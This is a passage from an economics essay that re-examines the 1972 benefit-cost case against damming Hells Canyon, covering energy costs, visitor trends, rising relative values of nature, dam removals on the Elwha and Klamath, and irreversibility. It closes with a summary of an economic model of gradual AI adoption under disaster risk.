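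Costs later started falling again. Gas plants that use their waste heat to drive a second turbine became far more efficient than the old steam plants, and shale drilling made their fuel cheap after about 2008. The cost of solar power fell by about 90% between 2010 and the early 2020s, and the cost of wind power fell by more than half. Progress in those years was faster than the 1972 article assumed.

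Cheap gas, wind and solar came too late to matter much to the calculation. The dam would have opened around 1976. At a 9 percent discount rate, the first ten years of a fifty-year life account for about 59 percent of the total weight, and the last twenty account for about 6 percent. The expensive decade after 1976 therefore counts for nearly ten times as much as the two decades that brought these cheaper sources.

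### What this did to the value of the dam

Krutilla and Cicchetti printed their model of power costs in full, so others can rerun it with different inputs. The figures here are new calculations from that model, in prices of about 1970. The dam was worth $13.8 million with technical progress of 4 percent a year and about $32 million with none.

Rising fuel prices make a larger difference. In the model, fuel is about a quarter of the cost of a steam plant. If the price of fuel had doubled in 1976 and stayed there, the steam plant would have cost about 24 percent more, and the dam would have been worth roughly $93 million. Krutilla had used this same sensitivity to the cost of steam power to argue against the dam.

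The $93 million is probably somewhat high for a coal plant, because coal prices fell back in the 1980s and 1990s and the calculation holds the dam's own cost fixed, even though the high interest rates of the late 1970s would have raised it. If the alternative had been one of the region's reactors, the dam would have saved far more. It is hard to construct a realistic case in which the dam was worth as little as $13.8 million.

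The 1972 comparison also only partly covered a dam's ability to raise or lower its output within minutes, which helps to balance a grid when the wind drops or the sun sets. If this had added $10 a year (about $80 in today's money) for each of High Mountain Sheep's 2 million kilowatts from 2006, the gain would have been $20 million a year, with a present value in 1976 of only about $15 million. Rules to protect salmon would also have limited how freely the operators could hold back and release water, since the government listed several Snake River runs as endangered or threatened in the early 1990s.

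The failed forecast weakens the conclusion that the dam should go ahead "immediately, if at all", which was based on the assumption that the dam could only lose value by waiting. After 1970 it became clear that both coal and nuclear power would be expensive in the region, which strengthened the case for building. The option to build later, worthless in Krutilla's model, would therefore have had some value in the 1980s. By then Congress had ruled out new dams in the canyon, though a later Congress could have changed the law.

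### Visitors to wild places

The assumption that visits would grow by 10 percent a year for twenty years, or almost sevenfold in total, looked cautious at the time. About 550 people ran the Colorado River through the Grand Canyon in 1965, and more than 16,000 did in 1972, after which the National Park Service capped the number. Recorded use of wilderness also rose quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, but it grew much more slowly afterwards and came nowhere near a sevenfold increase in the next twenty years.

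The first-year figures already included some of the expected boom. They were based on assumed growth between 1969 and 1976 of nearly 9 percent a year in streamside recreation, 5 percent in deer hunting and 9 percent in elk hunting.

Later records are hard to compare with these numbers, partly because agencies counted different things. The 1969 survey recorded "recreation days", which required only an hour in the canyon, and Krutilla and Cicchetti converted them to "visitor-days" of twelve hours. The conversion turned 9,559 recreation days of fishing from the bank downstream into 2,333 visitor-days, and 18,755 recreation days in the boat survey into 28,132 visitor-days. A change of unit alone could therefore look like a fall in one activity and a rise in another. The Forest Service kept its records in twelve-hour units for decades, then in 2000 began to estimate the number of visits from interviews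 with people leaving its land.

The area covered by the records changed as well. The national wilderness system had about 9 million acres in 1964 and has about 111 million now, more than half of them in Alaska. Total use could therefore rise because Congress had designated land that people were already visiting. The Forest Service limits summer launches on the wild stretch of the Snake, as the Park Service does in the Grand Canyon, so visitor counts there may stay flat even as more people seek permits. Cicchetti's demand model allowed for this by capping visits at the capacity of Hells Canyon.

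National parks have the longest consistent national record of recreation visits. Visits rose from about 287 million in 1987 to about 332 million in 2024, or 0.4 percent a year, while the population grew by about 0.9 percent a year. Most park visitors never go near a wilderness, so the figures are only a rough guide to Hells Canyon. Still, growth in line with population, at about 1 percent a year, is a far safer assumption for a long calculation than 10 percent.

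### How fast relative value rises

With visits growing slowly, the value of preserving the canyon depends on how fast the amount people will pay for each visit rises. Krutilla and Cicchetti assumed it would rise 5 percent a year. Economists can now estimate the rate from hundreds of surveys, using a formula in which the growth rate of relative value equals the difference between two growth rates divided by the elasticity of substitution.

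The largest collection is the global review of evidence by Drupp and colleagues, whose final version came out in 2025. They searched for studies in which people were asked directly what they would pay for a benefit from nature, such as cleaner air or a protected forest. Of 2,174 articles, 396 reported both average willingness to pay and average income in a usable form, giving 735 pairs of figures from 74 countries. They estimated how willingness to pay varies with income, controlling for factors such as the type of benefit and how people were asked.

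Willingness to pay was about 0.59 percent higher where income was 1 percent higher. Under the usual assumptions, this implies an elasticity of substitution of 1.70, with a range of 1.38 to 2.22, so on average people treat produced goods as fairly good substitutes for nature. For recreation and ecotourism, willingness to pay was 0.74 percent higher where income was 1 percent higher, so produced goods are somewhat poorer substitutes for these.

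The estimate also depends on the difference between the growth rates of income and nature's benefits. From 1993 to 2016, income per person grew by 1.82 percent a year worldwide. As a rough measure of nature's benefits, Drupp and colleagues averaged five indicators, including forest area, air quality and the state of threatened species. The average fell by 1.01 percent a year. Multiplying the gap of 2.83 percentage points by 0.59 gives growth of about 1.7 percent a year in the relative value of nature's benefits.

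The reported range of 1.40 to 1.92 percent is too narrow because the formula uses a proportional error as if it were in percentage points. Restoring the missing multiplication gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.1 percent. The estimate has also changed with the sample. A draft by Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2024) put the income figure at 0.8 and growth in relative value at 2.2 percent.

The income figure also varied widely around the worldwide average. It was 0.82 in Europe, 0.28 in Asia and 0.86 in North America, though the North American estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It was 1.91 in the richest quarter of the sample and 0.67 in the poorest. If that pattern is real, relative value will rise faster as the world gets richer, which is what Krutilla expected.

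Estimates for the same country can differ widely. Heckenhahn and Drupp (2024), in *Relative Price Changes of Ecosystem Services*, used 36 German studies and found an elasticity of substitution of only 0.30 to 0.34. They estimated that the relative value of ecosystem services grows by 4.06 to 4.60 percent a year, which is close to the 1972 assumption, but the margin of error was almost as large as the estimate. An earlier calculation for Germany, which used an elasticity from a worldwide study of biodiversity, had produced 0.73 percent.

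Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller (2025), in *Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods*, compared what people would pay for species of differing abundance. They found an elasticity of about 2 for species in general, but 0.88 for critically endangered ones. This suggests that a single elasticity understates how fast value rises when the last examples of something are at risk. The evidence is about species, though, and people may not think about canyons in the same way.

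All these studies infer substitution indirectly, by comparing richer and poorer respondents. Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, tried to measure it directly. They asked more than 2,000 Germans to repeatedly divide a budget between income and donations to plant forest trees, while the price of a tree changed. People who see the two as close substitutes will switch sharply towards whichever is cheaper, while those who see them as complements will keep a mixture of both. It made little difference whether the choices were real or hypothetical, or whether the income went to the participants or to the public.

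About 1,500 participants chose consistently enough to analyse. Their median elasticity of substitution was around 0.4, and the middle half ranged from about 0.1 to 1, so most of them treated forests and income as complements. The updated version, *Heterogeneous complementarity preferences and the value of nature* (Drupp, Meya and colleagues, 2026), reports the same median.

They also show that disagreement among people raises the average value of nature. In a society where income is twice as plentiful as nature and the two have equal weights, nature is worth 2 units of income to someone with an elasticity of 1 and 2⁴, or 16, to someone with an elasticity of 0.25. The average is 9. A single person with the average degree of complementarity, 2.5, would value it at 2^2.5, or 5.7. An analysis based on one typical person can therefore underestimate nature's total value.

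The experiment is the more direct test, but its setting is narrow. A donor who gives a steady amount to tree planting may be following a habit, and a choice over a small budget may be a poor guide to what a richer society would give up for a canyon. The surveys cover more countries and more kinds of nature, but their answers are mostly hypothetical, so neither method settles the question. If income grows by 1.82 percent a year and the supply of canyons is fixed, their relative value rises by about 1.1 percent a year with an elasticity of 1.7 and by about 4.6 percent with an elasticity of 0.4.

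### The 1972 calculation with later figures

The table uses these numbers to recalculate the break-even benefit, which is how large the canyon's first-year benefit must be to match the dam. Every row uses the original discount rate of 9 percent, and every row except the first assumes that visits grow by 1 percent a year with population. "Shrinking" means that nature as a whole declines by 1.01 percent a year, as in the global survey. The benchmark is still the $895,000 of recreation that Krutilla and Cicchetti measured.

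| Growth in the canyon's value | Dam worth $13.8 million (4% progress) | Dam worth $32 million (no progress) | Dam worth $93 million (fuel price doubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 main case | $80,000 | $185,000 | $540,000 |
| Elasticity 1.7, supply fixed (1.1% a year) | $935,000 | $2.2 million | $6.3 million |
| Elasticity 1.7, supply shrinking (1.7%) | $850,000 | $2.0 million | $5.7 million |
| Elasticity 0.4, supply fixed (4.6%) | $445,000 | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
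| Elasticity 0.4, supply shrinking (7.1%) | $109,000 | $250,000 | $735,000 |

If the 1972 forecast of demand had been right, the canyon would still have been worth more than the dam, even with the collapse of technical progress. The dam would have had to be worth about $154 million to match the canyon, and for that, steam power would have had to cost about 50 percent more than the conventional estimate throughout the fifty years.

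Slower growth in visits usually changes the result in favor of the dam. Power costs did not fall by 4 percent a year, so the last two columns apply. In those columns, the measured recreation benefits justify preservation only if nature is both very hard to replace and in general decline. In the other three rows with later figures, the dam is worth more than preservation on the benefits that Krutilla and Cicchetti counted. Their elevenfold margin came mainly from a recreation boom that slowed soon after they wrote.

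But they left out existence value because they didn't need it, and with the later figures they would. In the row with growth of 1.7 percent, if the dam is worth $32 million, preserving the canyon would have to be worth about $1.1 million more in the first year. The United States had about 73 million households in 1976, so each would have had to value the canyon's survival at about a cent and a half a year. If the dam is worth $93 million, the figure is about 7 cents. Nobody measured what Americans would have paid to keep Hells Canyon wild, and many had surely never heard of it. Still, a few cents per household is a small amount for the deepest canyon on the continent. The case for preserving it probably still holds, but it now depends far more on Krutilla's claim about what to count than on his two trends.

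### The sceptics' case

People may not go on wanting nature as much as they do now. Smith noted in 1975 that how readily people accept a substitute depends on their tastes, and economic theory does not imply that richer people will spend more on wild places. Americans made about 1.2 national park visits per person in 1987 and about 1.0 in 2024. People who grow up with other entertainment may care less about rivers than their grandparents did.

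The surveys cannot rule this out, because they compare rich and poor people at about the same time, whereas the forecast concerns people who live decades later. Drupp and colleagues acknowledge that repeated surveys find stable answers for up to about five years but not for longer. In their data, the income figure was 0.65 for surveys up to 2010 and 0.55 for later ones. This is weak evidence of a change in taste, because the difference is small and the later surveys covered different places. Visits are also an imperfect sign of how much people care, since someone who never goes to a park may still object to a dam in it.

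A second objection is that the answer depends too much on numbers that nobody knows well. In an example based on the World Bank's wealth accounts, Drupp and colleagues found that allowing for rising relative value adds 40 percent to the non-timber value of the world's forests over a century. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which other modellers have used, it would add about 280 percent. Published elasticities vary enough that an analyst could probably find one that produces a preferred result.

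The discount rate has a similar effect. In the same authors' estimate for nature as a whole, rising relative value adds 58 percent at a discount rate of 4 percent and 97 percent at 2 percent. For Hells Canyon, however, a lower rate can favor the dam, because it helps the dam more than it helps a canyon whose benefits grow slowly. With growth of 1.7 percent in relative value and 1 percent in visits, and the dam's value as published for 4 percent technical progress, the break-even benefit is about $700,000 at a discount rate of 10 percent, $850,000 at 9 percent and $960,000 at 8 percent. The canyon's $895,000 is therefore enough at 10 and 9 percent but not at 8 percent. At 2 percent, the canyon's total would again be infinite. The original calculation changed little between 8 and 10 percent, but this depended on its forecast of demand.

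The sceptics are right that no precise rate is defensible, but that does not justify holding relative values constant. Doing so is also a forecast, and the estimates above point to a rise.

### Rising values in official appraisal

Many governments already make this kind of adjustment for other things that markets do not sell, assuming that the value of saved travel time or better health rises with income. In *Science* in 2024, Drupp and colleagues proposed treating nature the same way, with its value rising in proportion to income, or by about 2 percent a year. This was a compromise between survey evidence at the time, which suggested that a 1 percent rise in income increased willingness to pay by 0.4 to 0.8 percent, and the figures some experts used, which were as high as 2 percent. The proposed increase is larger where nature is in decline. For an indicator of wildlife populations that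 has fallen steeply, it multiplies the present value more than thirteenfold, although a small share of species accounts for much of that fall.

The Netherlands has gone furthest towards such a rule. Under its guidance, analysts raise the value of all benefits from nature by 1 percent a year, though they may use another rate where a benefit is unusually scarce or hard to replace. The 1 percent came from an estimate based on 46 surveys about biodiversity. The later global figure of 1.7 percent suggests that the Dutch rate is too low. Canada and the Asian Development Bank also raise the value of environmental effects over time or discount them at a lower rate, but they use general rules of thumb. The World Bank's wealth accounts of 2021 kept the value of a hectare of forest constant after adjusting for inflation.

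Britain's Treasury considered a special discount rate for the environment and rejected it. HM Treasury's *Environmental Discount Rate Review Conclusion* (2021) called a lower rate an imprecise way to account for scarcity and left the headline rate at 3.5 percent. It said that analysts could already raise the values they assign to environmental effects over time. The environment department had at one time raised its values for air pollution damage by 2 percent a year. In practice, permission to adjust is weaker than a default rate, because each analyst has to find a number and defend it.

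The question came up again in a wider review of discounting that the Treasury commissioned in 2025. *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, by the independent reviewers Freeman and Groom (2026), devoted a chapter to relative prices and recommended that appraisals adjust for them. The Treasury kept the right to accept or reject their advice, and it published a formal response alongside the findings (HM Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026*, 2026).

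The United States moved towards such guidance and then away from it. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its instructions for analysing regulations, to lower the discount rate to 2 percent. In February 2024 it issued its first general guide to counting ecosystem benefits, which built on the new circular, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *OMB Finalized Guidance on Quantifying Ecosystem Services* (2024). The *Science* proposal had treated the drafting of that guide as a chance to bring rising values into American practice.

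President Trump revoked the revised circular on 31 January 2025, in the order that told agencies to remove ten rules for every new one (Bogardus 2025, *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*). The order reinstated the 2003 version. It also covered "all accompanying appendices, guidelines, and documents", according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. That wording appears to include the ecosystem guide, although it does not mention the guide by name.

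In April 2025 the budget office's director did the same for Circular A-94, which governs how federal spending is appraised. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, revoked the 2023 version and restored the 1992 version, whose standard discount rate is 7 percent. At that rate, a 1.7 percent annual rise in nature's relative value would add only about 31 percent to a century of benefits, compared with 97 percent at the 2 percent rate.

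## Whether a drowned canyon can be restored

Krutilla's case for rejecting a dam, even if it is worth more today than the canyon it would flood, depends on the loss being permanent. Fisher and colleagues called irreversibility fundamental to the problem, though they conceded in 1972 that it need not be absolute. They considered two ways developed land might become wild again.

One was restoration, which means paying to return a place to its earlier condition. They noted that this had worked on some old coal-mining land, but thought it irrelevant to an extinct species, an old-growth redwood forest or a flooded canyon.

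The other was natural reversion, which fits easily into their model. If developed land reverts to the wild at rate δ, an area D shrinks to D × e^(−δt) after t years. At 1 percent a year, 82 percent of the land is still developed after twenty years, whereas a planner who wants development to shrink by 5 percent a year would want only 37 percent still developed by then. Reversion at 1 percent a year hardly helps, and a reservoir doesn't revert at all while its owner maintains the dam.

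When they wrote, nobody had taken down a dam as high as 200 feet. Since then, crews have removed two dams from the Elwha River in Washington State and four from the Klamath River in Oregon and California.

### The Elwha and the Klamath

| | Elwha | Klamath |
|---|---|---|
| Dams removed | 2 | 4 |
| Height of the highest | 210 feet | 164 feet |
| First dam completed | 1913 | 1918 |
| Removal finished | August 2014 | October 2024 |
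| Approximate cost | $325 million | $450 million |

Demolition was a small part of the cost of removing the Elwha dams. Much of the rest went on buying the dams and protecting local water supplies from the silt behind them. The politics took far longer than the removal work. Congress authorised the project in 1992, but crews did not start until 2011. On the Klamath, the campaign for dam removal grew after more than 33,000 adult salmon died in 2002, and the last dam came out 22 years later.

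Salmon came back to both rivers almost at once. Biologists saw Chinook above the upper Elwha dam site within two weeks after demolition ended. Boulders then fell from the canyon walls and blocked the fish, so crews blasted a passage in 2015 and 2016.

Since then progress has been slow. McHenry, Pess and Anderson (2026), in *Spatial distribution of Chinook Salmon (Oncorhynchus tshawytscha) spawning in the Elwha River*, report that surveyors found 1,310 Chinook nests in the riverbed in 2014, a peak of 1,673 in 2019, and 867 in 2025. Eleven years after the river reopened, Chinook use only 35 percent of the habitat that should suit them, partly because rapids in one gorge have stopped nearly all of them since 2020. Managers planned to start carrying fish past the rapids in 2026.

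Most of these fish also come from hatcheries, which produced 82 to 85 percent of the Chinook that spawned in the river between 2020 and 2024. That share was at least 94 percent in the first years after removal, and the goal is zero. Other species have done better, and the 2025 surveyors counted a record 11,607 pink salmon. Planners had expected Chinook to need five to seven generations to reach the upper river, so it is too early to call the project a failure. NOAA Fisheries, the federal fisheries agency, expects Chinook and steelhead to take decades to return to historic numbers.

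Chinook spread much faster on the Klamath. Goodman, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Rewilding the upper Klamath River Basin*, used sonar to count fish passing the site of the lowest dam. They estimated 7,742 in 2024 and 13,310 in 2025, nearly a fifth of all Chinook that returned to the basin. Within two seasons, observers had seen Chinook along 88 percent of the river length where people had recorded them before the dams. The upper basin's unusually gentle terrain, with broad valleys and cold springs, probably helped.

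The 88 percent measures how far the fish have gone and is a poor guide to how many there are. Two smaller dams with fish ladders remain upstream. In 2025 a daytime camera recorded 2,497 fish passing the first and only 210 salmon passing the second, according to Inside Climate News' *20,000 Salmon Return to the Klamath*. National Fisherman's *Thousands of fall Chinook salmon return to Klamath River Basin* gives a preliminary estimate that the whole basin's fall run that year was about 61 percent of its 48-year average. All but the last of those 48 years came before the removal was complete.

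Chinook that migrate in spring, once abundant in the upper Klamath, have not come back. Their nearest lasting population is about 125 miles downstream of the lowest dam site. Two endangered sucker species in Upper Klamath Lake are still declining. Disease has also persisted. According to Active NorCal's *A parasite is infecting nearly half the young salmon* (2026), federal scientists found a dangerous parasite in 46 percent of the young Chinook they tested in spring 2026, up from 22 percent a year earlier. More encouragingly, California's wildlife agency, CDFW, reported about 65,000 wild young Chinook in one reopened creek. Klamath Chinook return at two to four years old, so most of the first generation born above the dam sites is still at sea.

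Plants needed more help than fish. On the Elwha, crews put in more than 300,000 native plants and sowed seed across the drained reservoir beds. Willow, alder and cottonwood soon grew thickly on the fine silt but grew poorly on the coarse gravel. On the Klamath, crews spread billions of native seeds over about 2,200 acres, and grasses and wildflowers came up within a year. Neither valley floor has an old forest, which would take centuries to grow.

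Removing a dam cannot give back what people lost while it stood. The Klamath Tribes, who live in the upper basin, lost their salmon when a dam was built downstream in 1909, according to the Sierra Club's *Pioneering Salmon Are Exploring Upper Klamath Basin*. Several generations lived their whole lives without a fish that had been central to their diet and culture.

These removals provide limited evidence about Hells Canyon. High Mountain Sheep would have been more than three times as high as the tallest dam removed from either river, with over ten times the generating capacity of the four Klamath dams combined. The Klamath dams' owner gave them up partly because a new licence would have required expensive fish passages. Owners give up old dams that earn little, so past removals provide the least evidence about the dams that would be hardest to give up. Campaigners have sought the removal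 of four large federal dams on the lower Snake, downstream of Hells Canyon, since the 1990s, but all four remain.

### What came out of Lake Powell

Glen Canyon, on the Colorado River in Utah and Arizona, is a closer match in size. Its dam is 710 feet high and began filling Lake Powell in 1963. The dam still stands, but drought and heavy water use have lowered the reservoir since 2000, and by early 2023 it was less than a quarter full.

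Much of what visitors mourned in the 1960s has come back into view. Hikers can again walk up side canyons that were deep under water, and streams there have cut down through the silt. Cottonwoods and willows that nobody planted have grown along the streams. Cathedral in the Desert, a sandstone chamber with a waterfall, has reappeared, and so have several rapids at the reservoir's upper end.

Other damage remains. Minerals from the water have left a white band on the cliffs, and silt near the river inlets is more than a hundred feet deep in places. Archaeologists recorded over 2,000 sites before the flooding, and waves and silt have since ruined or buried many of them. The main canyon is still under water, and a few wet years could flood the side canyons again.

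Glen Canyon's rock survived flooding, so nobody has needed to replicate it, although Fisher and colleagues gave a flooded canyon as an example of something nobody could replicate. Krutilla's "grand geomorphologic wonders" are the part of a canyon that best withstands a reservoir. A salmon run, an old forest or a village site is much more fragile.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People call a change irreversible when it is physically impossible to undo. An extinct fish stock, a washed-out archaeological site and the Klamath Tribes' missed salmon harvests are irreversible losses in this sense.

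Economists also call a change irreversible when undoing it would cost too much. That judgment depends on prices and on what people want, so it can change. The Elwha dams were irreversible in this sense until the public came to value the river more than the dams' modest supply of power.

Finally, undoing a change does not always restore the original. The Elwha River flows freely again, but most of its spawning Chinook come from a hatchery. Because even an expensive restoration can fall short in this way, the cost of removing a dam understates the loss.

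The 1972 calculation treats the loss of the canyon as permanent, but its conclusion does not depend on that. Suppose the High Mountain Sheep dam came down after fifty years at no cost and the canyon recovered overnight. The losses would then stop in year 50, but the break-even figure would rise only to about $110,000, still far below the measured value of recreation.

Including the cost of removing the dam nearly cancels even that change. If removal cost as much as construction, $257 million, the present value of that cost would be about $3.5 million at a 9 percent discount rate. Subtracting it from the dam's value brings the break-even figure back to within about $5,000 of the original.

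If the discount rate is 9 percent, relative value grows at 1.7 percent and visits grow at 1 percent, the years after the fiftieth make up only about 5 percent of the canyon's value. A loss that lasts for the life of a dam is therefore nearly as bad as one that lasts forever. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the years after the fiftieth would make up most of the value.

Partial restoration has a larger effect on the argument for waiting to learn more. Take the earlier two-period example, in which the dam yields 10 each time and the canyon yields 6, then either 30, with probability 0.3, or 2. Now let the planner remove the dam between the periods at a cost of K and recover a share s of the canyon's value. Removal makes sense only if that value turns out to be high, so building now is worth

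17 + 0.3 × max(10, 30s − K)

Waiting is still worth 22. If restoration recovers 80 percent of the canyon's value and costs 4, building first is worth 23, so it is the better choice. If restoration recovers only 60 percent at the same cost, building first is worth 21.2 and the planner should wait. The two choices are equal when restoration yields 16.7 after costs, or about 56 percent of the canyon's original value. In this example, waiting can therefore be the better choice even if the canyon can be partly restored, but not if restoration yields more than that. A delay like the nineteen years between the Elwha law and the start of work would reduce the value of restoration, and the planner would have to allow for it.

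### Plastic trees and forged paintings

The share s depends on what people will accept as a recovery. In 1973 the planner Martin Krieger argued in *Science* that they could learn to accept a great deal. His article, "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?", took its title from the artificial trees that Los Angeles County had recently installed along a boulevard, and he saw very little wrong with them.

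Krieger reasoned that rarity is partly social. People learn from books, advertising and one another which places are special, so they also learn to want rare environments. If so, a government could teach them to enjoy environments that are cheap to supply, and could build more of them. He also worried that money spent guarding remote places for well-off visitors might do more good if it were spent on the poor.

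Krieger's argument challenges Krutilla more deeply than a forecast of cheap coal does. Krutilla took people's love of wild places as given and asked what it was worth. If Krieger is right, policy can raise the elasticity of substitution between canyons and produced goods, and the value of canyons need not keep rising. Benefit-cost analysis offers no good answer, because it provides no basis for ranking one taste above another. It can only measure what people would pay today, which may include something to keep their grandchildren from being taught to prefer artificial substitutes.

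Sagoff, in *On Preserving the Natural Environment* (1974), agreed with Krieger that artificial wilderness could satisfy its users. He thought this showed the weakness of defending nature on the grounds that it satisfies people.

In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot proposed a different basis for the defence. He attacked what he called the restoration thesis, the claim that restoring a natural place later makes up for destroying it. Mining companies in Australia were using this claim to win permission to dig up coastal dunes. Elliot granted, for the sake of argument, that they could rebuild the dunes so well that nobody could tell the difference. He still thought the rebuilt dunes would lack something, because part of a wild place's value lies in how it came to exist.

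Elliot's main comparison was with art. Someone who has been promised a Vermeer and receives a perfect copy has reason to be disappointed. If a thief secretly swaps the original for the copy, the owner has lost something without knowing it. Elliot thought that a hiker who mistakes a replanted forest for an ancient one is in the same position, so the hiker's enjoyment, which is what Krieger cared about, does not show that nothing has been lost.

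One objection is that every wilderness is now artificial, since it survives only because governments draw boundaries and enforce rules. Elliot replied that preventing damage differs from repairing it, because a protected forest keeps the unbroken history that a replanted one lacks. He thought a forest that regrows by itself is closer to the original but still lacks that continuity. The same would be true of the cottonwoods regrowing in Glen Canyon.

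The comparison with forgery fits a drained canyon less well than a rebuilt dune. Glen Canyon's walls are a damaged original, like a Vermeer with water stains. The comparison fits the Elwha's Chinook even less well, because the hatchery bred them from the river's own surviving stock. Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the forgery analogy and distinguishes restoration that serves as an excuse for new destruction from restoration that repairs past harm. The Elwha project is plainly repair, whereas a promise in 1969 to remove the High Mountain Sheep dam one day would have been much closer to an excuse for building it.

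Elliot called origin an additional reason for preservation and accepted that other values could outweigh it. He also advised environmentalists to argue first that restorations fail in practice, since that persuades people who do not share his view. That argument can still be made about the Elwha and the Klamath, but it is weaker than it was in 1982.

### What makes permanence a reason

In the 1970s, economists had encountered the objection that everything is irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took it seriously in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), pointing out that someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can ever use that oil during those years. By the same reasoning, a region that leaves Hells Canyon alone permanently loses the electricity it could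 have had in the meantime.

Either choice uses up time, but a region that leaves a canyon undammed can still build later. Once it builds the dam, it can no longer choose to have the canyon back, or at least not cheaply and intact.

Even in this narrower sense, irreversibility alone does not justify preventing a change. The change must also be large and for the worse. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth, which never grows back but which few people miss. Similarly, a permanent but tiny rise in global temperature would not justify an expensive policy.

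What is lost must also be hard to replace. Sunstein puts this in ethical terms, describing the loss of something qualitatively distinct, such as a species, that people do not value the way they value money. He adds that such things are not infinitely valuable and that people trade them off all the time. Krutilla made the point by arguing that other power plants can supply a dam's electricity. Both arguments lead to the same conclusion about Hells Canyon, although Sunstein gives no figure to compare with the one for the dam.

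Size and scarcity explain why a permanent loss is costly, but not why a planner should wait when the dam looks better on average. Waiting makes sense only if the planner is uncertain and expects to learn more in time to use the information. Sunstein takes these conditions from Fisher and concludes that regulators should sometimes pay a premium to keep their options open.

As in climate policy, the premium for avoiding irreversible harm can favour either side. Sunstein notes that cutting fossil fuel use may mean more nuclear power, which has lasting risks. Preserving Hells Canyon could have meant more fossil fuel use. A coal plant built in place of the dam would have released millions of tons of carbon dioxide a year, much of which would stay in the air for centuries. The 1972 comparison left this out. At present-day estimates, the damage from that carbon could easily outweigh the value of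 the recreation that Krutilla and Cicchetti measured, though a nuclear plant would have avoided most of the emissions.

How easily a decision can be reversed depends on institutions as well as on physical conditions. Sunstein cites a 1989 opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that courts should often halt projects that agencies had approved without a proper environmental study. Breyer's reason was that officials are much less willing to tear down a project than to refuse to start one. A study completed after construction has begun may therefore change nothing, even if stopping would still be physically easy. Idaho Power's three dams in Hells Canyon have kept salmon out of the upper Snake for more than sixty years, and all three are still operating.

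## Arguments for and against delaying AI to learn more

In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The argument for a pause resembles Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument for preserving a canyon, which is that people will know more later, but by then it may be too late to use what they learn. Several economists and lawyers have since applied that reasoning to AI and reached opposite conclusions. They disagree about which step is hard to undo and how people would discover that it was a mistake.

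### The case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, but nobody knows at the start whether it does. Their examples include disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks that disrupt production.

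The damage in each sector is proportional to the quality of the new technology, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. After a disaster, the planner would like every sector to return to the old technology, but each sector has some chance of being stuck with the new one. For example, schools that had built their teaching around chatbots might be unable to drop them even after finding that the chatbots harmed learning.

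The planner learns just by waiting, as in Arrow and Fisher's model. If a disaster is coming, it has a fixed chance of arriving each year, so every year without one makes the planner slightly more confident that none is coming.

Before any disaster, the planner should switch a sector to the new technology if this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it:

Q_N − Q_O > μ × λ × η × [Q_O/(i − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N/(i − g_N)]

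Here Q_O and Q_N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and i is the discount rate. The probability that a disaster is coming is μ, its yearly chance of arriving if it is coming is λ, and the chance that the sector cannot switch back is η. A disaster does yearly damage equal to d times the sector's output. The bracket adds up the permanent losses of a sector that cannot switch back, which are the old output it can no longer produce and the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

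In their numerical case, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser harms. If a disaster is going to happen, it happens after twenty years on average. Half the sectors using AI at that point cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

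In one example, a disaster would cause damage of three times a sector's output, and the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year. By year 30 the probability of a disaster has fallen to about 5 percent. Switching would raise that year's output by 20 percent, but the expected loss is 29 percent of the old output, so the sector should wait. In year 36 the gain is 24 percent and the expected loss is 23 percent, so it should switch.

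Acemoglu and Lensman found that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. The table gives the path in more detail, newly calculated from their formula:

| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors using AI, 2.6% growth | Sectors using AI, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
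| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption speeds up because the expected loss is proportional to the probability of a disaster, so each time that probability halves, the planner can accept roughly twice the damage. The planner adopts AI in hardly any sectors as the probability falls from 20 to 10 percent, but in most of them as it falls from 5 to 2.5 percent.

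The faster technology spreads more slowly because a stuck sector's losses grow with the technology's quality. At a 4 percent discount rate, a net loss that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows at 2.6 percent a year and $500 if it grows at 3.8 percent. In year 36 the faster technology would nearly double output in the sector from the example, but the expected loss is about twice the gain. Delaying adoption by a year gives up only one year of extra output out of a very long stream. Faster growth brings adoption forward only in the safest sectors, from about year 18 to year 9.

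This result is fragile because it depends on a discount rate barely above the growth rate. With a discount rate of 6 percent and everything else unchanged, the faster technology should reach every sector by about year 24 and the slower one by about year 31, which reverses the order. The result also depends on the assumption that damage exceeds the technology's benefits. The paper shows that faster growth can justify faster adoption when damage doesn't exceed the benefits.

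Their case for regulation is stronger. Firms ignore harm that falls on other people, so they adopt AI sooner than the planner would. In one illustration, the damage in a sector is five times its output, but firms bear only about 2.2 times output. They finish adopting AI around year 31 with the slower technology and year 40 with the faster one, while the planner would finish around years 43 and 59. A government could correct this by taxing the use of AI in each sector according to the expected harm that its firms ignore. If it cannot set a different tax for each sector, it could keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

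### Learning by use

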